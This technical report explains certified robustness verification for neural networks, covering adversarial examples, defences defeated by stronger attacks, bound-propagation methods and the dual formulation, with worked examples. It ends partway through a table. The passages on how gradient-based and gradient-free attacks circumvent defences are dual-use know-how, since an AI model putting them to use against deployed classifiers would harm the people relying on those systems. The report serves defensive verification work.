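# Certified Robustness of Neural Networks: Worst-Case Bounds, the Dual Approach, and the Comparison of Two Networks

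## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change from a stated set, applied to a given input, can alter a neural network's output by more than a stated amount. Finding such proofs is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs instead of testing them.

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to every result. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

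### Adversarial examples and broken defences

A network can score well on ordinary test data and still fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines such an adversarial example by three conditions: the altered input is close to the original, a person would give both the same label, and the network labels the original correctly but gives the altered input a different label. In one example, changing a single pixel makes a network classify a green traffic light as red. In another, two misspelt words change a network's classification of a medical record from "positive" to "negative".

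An attack is an algorithm that searches the allowed range of inputs for one that the network misclassifies. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes how the scores change with each input number, moves the input slightly to lower the correct class's score relative to a rival's, pulls the input back if it has left the allowed range, and repeats. A convenient quantity to minimize is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. The attack succeeds once the margin against any rival is negative.

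In 2017 and 2018 many groups proposed defences and reported good accuracy under attacks of this type. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine of these defences from one conference, excluding those with proofs. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient that the attack follows, which made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

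One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, through which no useful gradient passes. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, when an attacker could move each pixel value by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues computed the scores with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth substitute, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47% accuracy. Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over random draws brought accuracy to zero.

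Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, came to the same view with an attack that needs no gradient at all. It tries small random changes and estimates from the scores which way to move. They first repeated each defence's original evaluation under common conditions and then ran stronger attacks:

| Defence | Images | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
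|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the image) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | under 47% |
| Non-differentiable input transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

Adversarial training held up, but even its 47% is only an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, judged that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be wrong. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, so withstanding a particular attack does not prove that the defence is robust. A certificate has to cover every attack within the allowed changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

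### The set of allowed changes

A proof needs a precise statement, and "classifies dogs correctly" is not precise enough. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to state. A network is robust around an input with a known label if it gives the same answer for every input in a chosen set of changed versions of it. Human judgement is needed only to choose the set, which should be small enough that the correct label is the same throughout.

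Three perturbation sets are common:

- In an ℓ∞ set of radius ε, every input number may change by at most ε, all of them at once. The set is a box.
- In an ℓ2 set, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs is at most ε. The set is a ball.
- An ℓ0 set limits how many input numbers may change, say to k of them. Verifiers often combine it with a cap on the size of each change.

These sets allow quite different changes. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel changes by 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 distance of 1, but the resulting image is far outside the ℓ∞ set of radius 0.1. A network can therefore resist one kind of change and not the other. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that a defence fitted to ℓ∞ changes remained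 highly susceptible to ℓ2 and ℓ0 changes. A certificate for one set also covers another only if the first set contains the second.

### Verification as a search for the worst case

The other half of the statement concerns the output. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write the required property as one or more linear inequalities of the form

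c·f(x) + d ≤ 0

where f(x) is the list of final scores and c and d are fixed numbers. The inequality is the specification, and its left side is the violation, the amount by which an output breaks it. For robustness with correct class i and rival class j, c has 1 in position j, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and d is zero. The violation is then fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x), which is the margin with its sign reversed. Ten classes mean nine rivals and nine inequalities, and a verifier can take them one at a time. Other properties fit the same form, for example that raising an input never lowers a predicted value.

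Verification now becomes an optimisation problem: maximise c·f(x) + d over every x in the perturbation set. If the maximum is zero or less, no input in the set breaks the specification, and the property is proved. If the maximum is positive, an input that attains it is a counterexample. (At exactly zero two classes may tie, which some definitions rule out by asking for a strict inequality.)

A verifier can certify robustness by finding any upper bound on the maximum violation that is zero or less, without computing the maximum itself. An attack gives a lower bound, because the maximum is at least as large as the violation at any input the attack has tried.

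A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], which is the ℓ∞ set of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), and take the claim that f ≤ 2.5. The violation is f − 2.5. Each ReLU is the larger of zero and the expression inside it. Their sum is therefore the largest of the four totals that come from choosing, for each ReLU, either zero or its expression:

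f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1)

Each input has absolute value at most 1, so none of the four totals can exceed 2. At the point (1, 0), both ReLUs equal 1 and f equals 2, so the maximum of f is 2. The largest violation is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the claim holds with a margin of 0.5. If a verifier could show only that f ≤ 2.6, its bound would be correct but wouldn't prove the claim.

### Sound and complete verifiers

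*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three results a verifier may return: the property holds, the property fails, or unknown. A sound verifier returns "holds" only when the property holds. A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and it reports a failure only when the property fails.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how often it reaches a proof. Many of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If the whole set satisfies the specification, so does the network. If part of the set violates the specification, the network may still satisfy it, because it may never produce the violating outputs. The dual method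 of Dvijotham and colleagues is also sound but incomplete, because its bound is always valid but can be too loose to prove a true property. When such a verifier fails to find a proof, that does not show that an adversarial example exists.

A network's true robust accuracy on a test set is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and for which the perturbation set contains no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share because it counts only correctly classified inputs that a sound verifier has proved robust. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound because every input counted in true robust accuracy survives any attack within the perturbation set.

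Suppose a network classifies 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack causes errors on 160 of those, and a verifier certifies 650 as robust. Attacked accuracy is 80%, certified accuracy is 65%, and the true robust accuracy is between the two. A stronger attack might succeed on some of the 150 images that withstood the attack but were not certified, and a tighter verifier might certify others.

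Given enough time, a complete verifier either certifies each input or finds an adversarial example for it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) did this for an MNIST classifier and ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest, so the robust accuracy on those images at that radius is exactly 95.62%. The result covers only this finite set of images and a small neighbourhood around each one.

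### Why exact answers are expensive

For a linear classifier, the largest violation over an ℓ2 set of radius ε is the violation at the original input plus ε times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Activation functions make the worst case harder to compute. In the example above, two ReLUs gave four totals to compare. With k ReLUs there can be 2^k combinations of "zero" and "not zero", and each leaves a linear problem that a computer solves quickly. But twenty ReLUs can give about a million combinations, and a hundred can give about 10^30.

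No known method avoids this growth on every network, and there is strong reason to think that none exists. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every instance would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of search have found none. Later authors credit this result to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact verifier. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired mistakes in the original proof, including a component that was supposed to accept only inputs near 0 or 1 but also accepted everything in between.

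The repaired argument turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause consists of three conditions joined by "or".

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true.
2. For each input x, two ReLUs compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½). The result is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.
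3. For each clause, one ReLU computes a penalty, which is zero when the clause is satisfied and positive when all three of its parts are false.
4. The output is the sum of the terms from step 2 minus all the penalties.

The output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Proving that it always stays below n/2 therefore amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. The network in this construction has a single hidden layer and a single output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Dvijotham and colleagues give a similar hardness argument for sigmoid networks, so smooth activation functions do not remove the difficulty either. Comparing two networks is no easier in general, because one of them may be a constant.

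*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also shows that, under a standard assumption about 3SAT, no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case than listing all the regions on which the network is linear. The time this takes grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d) for n neurons, ℓ layers and d inputs, and d is 784 for an MNIST image. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves a related result about the smallest change to an input that fools a network, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of that change to within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons.

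In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined whether the hard cases depend on finely tuned weights by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way, so the hardness does not depend on such tuning. The theorem concerns the worst starting network an adversary could choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

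Experience suggests that many are not. The mixed-integer verifier behind the MNIST result also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, and training can make quickly computed bounds on a network tight. But nobody can guarantee that an exact verifier will finish in reasonable time on a given network. A fast incomplete verifier will finish, but its bound may be far above the true maximum. On the two-ReLU example, the bound can exceed the true maximum by 0.5 and still certify robustness.

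## Bounding each layer in turn

A simple way to bound a network's output is to compute a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. This use of interval arithmetic is called interval bound propagation. It needs no optimisation solver, and most of the tighter methods start from its limits.

### Interval arithmetic

Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and the inputs x lie between l and u. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the upper limit, and a negative weight when its input is at the lower limit. The calculation therefore splits W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones:

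lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The activation function comes next. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so applying the function to both limits gives the limits on its output. These become the input limits for the next layer.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) stores each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of four, and bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

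In the two-ReLU example, both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the values entering the ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both values lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and their sum f lies between 0 and 4. The bound f ≤ 4 is correct but too loose to prove the claim f ≤ 2.5, which is true because the maximum of f is 2.

The gap arises because the two neurons share their inputs. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no input brings both to 2. But the two separate intervals describe a box that includes the corner where both outputs equal 2. The next layer would start from this oversized box, so the excess can build up in a deep network. Gowal and colleagues accept that the bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks, but they get good results by training networks for which the bounds are tight, as a later section describes.

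Some of the looseness is easy to avoid at the output. Suppose two class scores are a + 1 and a, where a lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 3] for the first and [0, 2] for the second, so the second seems able to exceed the first by up to 1. Subtracting the formulas before bounding them shows that the second is always 1 lower. Gowal and colleagues apply this idea by merging the last affine layer with the specification.

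### The triangle relaxation

A tighter bound has to keep some of the relation between a neuron's input and its output. How hard that is depends on the neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout the perturbation set, and its output equals its input z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive throughout, and its output is 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and its output is z for some inputs and 0 for others.

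Active and inactive neurons are linear over the whole set, so a verifier can treat them exactly. Only unstable neurons need a relaxation.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). A convex region contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so any convex region that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle with these three corners. The triangle also contains the graph, which runs along two of its edges. It is therefore the smallest convex region that does. Writing a for the neuron's output, three inequalities describe it:

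a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper edge joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l). In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the edge gives the constraint a ≤ z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle includes every value from 0 to 1. The triangle's area is u|l|/2, so halving both limits cuts it to a quarter. The tightness of the pre-activation bounds therefore matters a great deal in every method that follows.

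### The linear program

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, combined these triangles into one set of linear constraints for the whole network. With y for the final scores, the bound is the solution of this problem:

maximise c·y + d, subject to

- the limits on every input
- the equation z = Wa + b for every affine layer, where a is the output of the layer before
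- the three triangle inequalities for every unstable neuron, and a = z or a = 0 for every stable one

This is a linear program, and reliable solvers for linear programs have existed for decades. Every computation of the real network satisfies the constraints, so the optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum, obtained without a search. Ehlers used the constraints inside a search, to rule out cases in which no violation was possible.

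For the two-ReLU example, the optimum is 3. One solution has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which gives z1 = z2 = 1. The real ReLUs output 1 each at this point, but the triangles allow up to 1.5 each.

Solving the linear program can also tighten its constraints. Ehlers minimises and maximises the value of every node in turn to get new limits l and u, then redraws the triangles and repeats. In the example this changes nothing, because −2 and 2 are already the exact limits on z1 and z2. It helps in deeper networks, but every round requires solving two linear programs per node.

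Ehlers also covers max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs. The output is at least as large as each input, and at most the sum of the inputs minus the sum of their lower limits, plus the largest lower limit. The upper bound holds because every input other than the largest is at least as large as its own lower limit.

### Substituting back to the input

Two methods get similar bounds without a solver. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Both methods keep the triangle's upper edge and replace its two lower edges with a single line αz, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at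 most z when z is positive.

An upper bound then takes five steps:

1. Write the quantity to bound as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by one of its lines: the upper line if its weight is positive, the lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z by its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms. This step is exact.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
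5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ set the maximum is the value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓ2 set, the length of the coefficient vector replaces that sum.

On the example, both ReLU outputs have weight 1, so both get their upper lines:

f ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The two x2 terms cancel. They could not cancel in interval arithmetic, which had already replaced z1 and z2 with numbers. Singh and colleagues use the same small network in the first part of their worked example and also get 4 from intervals and 3 from substitution. The linear program also gave 3, so none of these methods has yet proved that f ≤ 2.5.

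The method keeps only one lower line per neuron to limit computation. If it kept both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, each substitution could use either one, and a sum over p neurons would produce up to 2^p different bounds.

Step 2 requires pre-activation bounds for every neuron. CROWN gets them by treating each hidden layer as if it were the output and running the procedure from there. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, the total time grows as m²n³. This is far slower than interval arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues handled a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. In their tests on small networks, solving a linear program for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN.

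The same steps work for smooth activation functions once each has an upper and a lower line. The sigmoid is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. Where l ≥ 0, a straight line between the end points lies below the curve, and a tangent lies above it. Where u ≤ 0, the tangent is the lower line and the line between the end points is the upper one. If the interval includes both signs, CROWN uses a line that starts at one end point and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, with the point of contact found by binary search. These functions added about 20% to the running time.

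### Choosing the slope of the lower line

The bound on f never used a lower line, because both weights were positive. Changing one sign shows why the slope matters. Take

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

over the same inputs. Its true maximum is 2, at the point (1, 1). An upper bound now needs the upper line for the first ReLU and the lower line for the second:

g ≤ (z1/2 + 1) − αz2 = (½ − α)x1 + (½ + α)x2 + 1

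With α = 1 the largest value over the box is 3. With any α from 0 to ½ it is 2, which is exact.

CROWN sets α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Here u and |l| are equal, so CROWN uses α = 1 and gives an upper bound of 3. DeepPoly uses the same rule, except that it sets α to 0 when u and |l| are equal, and gives 2. Interval arithmetic also gives 2, since the first ReLU is at most 2 and the second is at least 0. So a linear bound with a badly chosen slope can be looser than interval arithmetic. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and use the smaller one.

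An adaptive rule is still better than a fixed one on average. Fast-Lin, from the earlier *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses a fixed rule that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper edge. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, using binary search to find the largest radius each could certify. The adaptive rule raised the average ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but increased the time per image from 9 to 17 seconds.

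The area rule sets each neuron's slope separately, without accounting for how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, choose the slopes by their effect on the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. It starts from CROWN's slopes and tightens the bound by projected gradient descent on the slopes instead of the input, keeping each slope between 0 and 1. In the example, the bound on g equals 2α + 1 for slopes above ½. From α = 1, a gradient step of size 0.25 moves the slope to ½ and the bound from 3 to 2. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a user can stop the search at any time.

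The slopes correspond to dual variables of the linear program, the multipliers explained in the next section. With the best slopes and the same pre-activation bounds, α-CROWN therefore reaches the linear program's optimum. It can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, which takes l and u as fixed numbers, because α-CROWN computes them with backward passes whose slopes can be optimized too. No choice of slopes helps for f, because the limits on z1 and z2 are already exact and, as we saw with the linear program, separate triangles for the two neurons can't give a bound below 3.

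### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to keep track of shared inputs. Liu and colleagues define it as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient that ranges freely over [−1, 1]. Several neurons can depend on the same coefficient. In the example, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are coefficients. Then z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, and the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond that has half the area of the interval box and excludes the corner where both equal 2.

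Affine layers turn one zonotope exactly into another. An unstable ReLU needs a relaxation, and because a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, the upper and lower lines have to be parallel. Here the output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, and a new coefficient gives its position between them:

a1 = z1/2 + ½ + e3/2

a2 = z2/2 + ½ + e4/2

The sum is e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which again is at most 3. Its lower limit is −1, though f is never negative and DeepPoly's lower lines give 0. Each unstable neuron adds a coefficient, so the description grows with depth, but zonotopes still work at a useful scale. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents a zonotope verifier, DeepZ, that proved 97% of its test cases on a network with 88,500 hidden units, for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. This report later uses zonotopes to bound the difference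 between two networks.

### Cost and tightness

The two small functions show how the methods compare. Both have a true maximum of 2.

| Method | Main cost | Bound on f | Bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | About two runs of the network | 4 | 2 |
| Zonotopes | One forward pass, with a new coefficient for each unstable neuron | 3 | 2 |
| CROWN | One backward pass from every layer | 3 | 3 |
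| DeepPoly | One backward pass from every layer | 3 | 2 |
| α-CROWN | CROWN repeated for each gradient step | 3 | 2 |
| Linear program | A solver run for each bound, plus two per neuron to tighten the triangles | 3 | 2 |

Verifiers often combine methods to save computation. For example, a verifier can use intervals for all the hidden layers and make a single backward pass from the output, which avoids most of CROWN's work but starts from wider triangles. On large networks, α-CROWN is more practical than the linear program because its passes consist of matrix operations that graphics processors run in parallel, while standard linear programming solvers make little use of such hardware.

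### Networks that are not simple chains

In the networks described so far, each layer feeds only the next. Many modern networks have branches, or skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, and early implementations needed a new derivation for each design. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that removed that need. It represents a network as a graph of elementary operations, each with its own rule for passing bounds backwards, much as machine-learning software computes gradients automatically.

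When a node feeds several branches, the library adds the weights from all of them before continuing the backward pass through that node. Suppose a ReLU with limits −2 and 2 feeds two branches, and the backward pass brings back a weight of 2 along one and −2 along the other. The weights cancel when added, so the neuron has no effect on the bound. If the pass handled the branches separately, it would use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other, and with α = ½ the bound would rise unnecessarily by 2.

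Xu and colleagues used the library to compare methods on language models. They took a Transformer with ordinary training that judged the sentiment of sentences with 82.0% accuracy, and allowed an attacker to replace words with synonyms. For one replaced word, intervals certified 0.6% of the test sentences, linear bounds carried forward from the input certified 60.6%, and a final backward pass raised that to 65.0%. For up to six words, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%. But on an LSTM, an older type of language network, none of these methods certified more than 0.6% after ordinary training.

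LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, rebuilt α-CROWN in C++ so that verifiers written in languages other than Python can call it directly. Luna runs interval propagation, then CROWN, then the slope search. It keeps separate slopes for each backward pass and for upper and lower bounds, since a slope that suits one may not suit another. The search optimizes only the output bound and might loosen a hidden layer's bounds, so Luna always uses the tightest bounds found so far.

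LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, running each tool for 20 gradient steps. On CPUs, Luna's average output intervals were narrower on five sets, equal on four and very slightly wider on two. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 problems within the limit of five minutes per problem, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On GPUs, both finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times faster. Problems count as finished even if the bound was too loose to prove the property.

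Luna handles convolutions, skip connections and ReLUs, but it can't yet process the softmax and bilinear operations in Transformers. It couldn't handle five of the competition's 16 regular sets. Its guarantees also hold only up to rounding error, which a later section covers.

Every such tool needs a rule for each operation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that the standard rules cover a fixed list of operations that excludes the equations of motion of a vehicle or robot controlled by a network. They construct linear upper and lower bounds for such equations and add them to the graph, so one backward pass can cover the network and the machine together over several time steps. They combine these bounds with case splitting. Today's leading verifiers also combine bounds with case splitting, and some use β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN to account for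 the splits.

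## How the dual formulation bounds the worst case

Ehlers's linear program needs a solver and handles only piecewise-linear activation functions, limits that the dual approach of Dvijotham and colleagues avoids. The dual approach removes the equations that connect one layer to the next. It then adds the difference between the two sides of each equation to the objective, weighted by a multiplier, also called a dual variable. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound on the violation, so a verifier can start from any choice and improve it step by step.

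### The network as a list of equations

Number the affine layers from 0 to m − 1. Write a₀ for the network's input, zₖ for the values that enter the activation functions of layer k, and aₖ₊₁ for the values that leave them. The largest violation is the solution of this problem:

maximise c·aₘ + d, subject to

- a₀ lies in the perturbation set
- zₖ = Wₖaₖ + bₖ for every layer k
- aₖ₊₁ = h(zₖ) for every layer k

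Here h is the activation function, which may differ from layer to layer. If the final scores have no activation function, h returns its input there. This is still the exact problem, and it is no easier to solve, because the equations determine every other variable once a₀ is chosen.

The method also needs lower and upper limits on every variable, which interval arithmetic can supply. As before, l and u are the limits on a pre-activation value.

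### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Give every neuron a multiplier μ for its affine equation and a multiplier λ for its activation equation, and move the equations into the objective:

c·aₘ + d + Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖaₖ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(aₖ₊₁ − h(zₖ))

Both sums run over the layers. The Lagrangian relaxation of the original problem maximises this expression over every a₀ in the perturbation set and every z and a within their limits, without requiring the equations to hold.

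The relaxed problem's maximum can't be smaller than the true maximum violation. For any input in the perturbation set, the values the real network computes respect all the limits, so the relaxed problem includes them. These values also satisfy the equations, so both brackets are zero and the expression equals c·aₘ + d, the violation at that input. The relaxed problem therefore includes every violation the network can produce, along with other values it can't. This property, called weak duality, holds whether the multipliers are positive, negative or zero.

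The multipliers can have either sign because the constraints are equations. An inequality needs a multiplier of one particular sign, since the wrong sign could lower the objective at a point the real network reaches. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) derives its bounds in a similar way, using multipliers of either sign for the affine equations and nonnegative multipliers for the upper and lower limits on the activation functions.

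Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, a short restatement of the original paper's method, that any multipliers giving a bound below zero are themselves a certificate. Anyone can check the proof by computing the bound once, however the verifier found the multipliers. The verifier can even use a neural network to predict them, which a later section on training covers.

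### Splitting the maximisation into small problems

With the equations gone, no constraint connects the variables of one layer to those of another. The multipliers are constants during the maximisation, so the verifier can collect the terms for each group of variables and maximise each group separately. Dvijotham and colleagues first replace the final output aₘ by h(zₘ₋₁), which amounts to fixing λₘ₋₁ at −c. That leaves three kinds of terms, in which Wᵀ is the transpose of W:

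- for the input: −(W₀ᵀμ₀)·a₀ − b₀·μ₀
- for the outputs of each hidden layer: (λₖ₋₁ − Wₖᵀμₖ)·aₖ − bₖ·μₖ
- for the pre-activation values of each layer: μₖ·zₖ − λₖ·h(zₖ)

The bound is the sum of the separate maxima, plus d.

The hidden outputs are the easiest variables to maximize over because their terms are linear and each output has its own lower and upper limits. An output with a positive coefficient takes its upper limit, and an output with a negative one takes its lower limit.

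The maximisation over pre-activation values splits into a separate one-variable problem for each neuron, in which the verifier maximises g(z) = μz − λh(z) for z between l and u. This problem uses the exact activation function h instead of bounding it with a triangle or a pair of lines.

For a ReLU, g is a straight line on each side of zero. Its maximum over the interval is therefore at one of the ends or at zero, and for an unstable neuron the verifier compares three numbers:

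g(l) = μl

g(0) = 0

g(u) = (μ − λ)u

For a stable neuron it compares only the two ends.

For a sigmoid σ, the maximum may also be at a point where the slope of g is zero. The slope is μ − λσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and setting it to zero gives a quadratic equation with the solutions

σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2

These give real points only if μ/λ is above 0 and at most ¼. The inverse of the sigmoid, log(s/(1 − s)), converts each solution s to a value of z. The verifier then compares g at the two ends of the interval and at any of these points inside it. For example, if μ = 0.16, λ = 1 and the limits are −2 and 2, the solutions are s = 0.2 and s = 0.8, which give z values of about −1.39 and 1.39. At −2, −1.39, 1.39 and 2, g is about −0.44, −0.42, −0.58 and −0.56, so the maximum is about −0.42.

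For tanh, the slope of g is zero where tanh(z) = ±√(1 − μ/λ), if 0 < μ/λ ≤ 1. The original paper prints both tanh solutions with the same sign and leaves the inverse out of its final sigmoid formula. Code that copies these formulas could miss the maximum of g and return a bound that is too low, which would make the verifier unsound.

A max-pooling unit depends on several inputs. The verifier treats each input in turn as the largest. For a given value of that input, the best value for each other input is the smallest or largest allowed, depending on the sign of its multiplier. Only the value of the largest input is then unknown, and a binary search finds its best value.

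An activation function without such a formula can still be bounded. The verifier divides the interval from l to u into pieces, adds upper bounds on μz and −λh(z) for each piece, and takes the largest sum. For a ReLU with μ = −½, λ = −1 and limits of −2 and 2, the exact maximum of g is 1. Treating the interval as one piece gives a bound of 3, two equal pieces give 2, and four give 1.5. Smaller pieces can bring the bound as close to 1 as needed.

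The last small problem concerns the input. If the perturbation set contains every input within distance ε of a nominal input x_nom, the largest value of −(W₀ᵀμ₀)·a₀ is

−(W₀ᵀμ₀)·x_nom + ε‖W₀ᵀμ₀‖

This norm is the dual of the norm that defines the set. For an ℓ∞ set, it is the sum of the absolute values, as in CROWN's last step. The paper's appendix omits the nominal point and the factor ε, but Liu and colleagues give the correct term for a box.

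Other input sets also work, as long as maximising a linear function over them is fast. If an attacker may change at most k input numbers, each by at most ε, the best attack changes the k numbers whose coefficients are largest in absolute value, so the sum of those absolute values replaces the norm. The set can also be discrete. For example, if the input lists edges of a graph that must form a spanning tree (a set that connects all the points without a loop), a standard algorithm finds the tree that maximises the function.

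### The bound on the two-ReLU example

The example f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has one layer of ReLUs, and its output adds them with weights c = (1, 1). Both entries of λ are therefore −1, and we only need to choose μ. We set μ = (−t, −t).

Each neuron contributes the maximum of −tz + ReLU(z) over [−2, 2]. The three values to compare are 2t at z = −2, 0 at z = 0, and 2 − 2t at z = 2. The zero never exceeds both of the others, because they add up to 2. For the input, −W₀ᵀμ = (2t, 0), so the term to maximise is 2t·x1, and its largest value over the box is 2t when t is at least zero. Altogether,

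f ≤ 2·max(2t, 2 − 2t) + 2t

| t | Each neuron | Input | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

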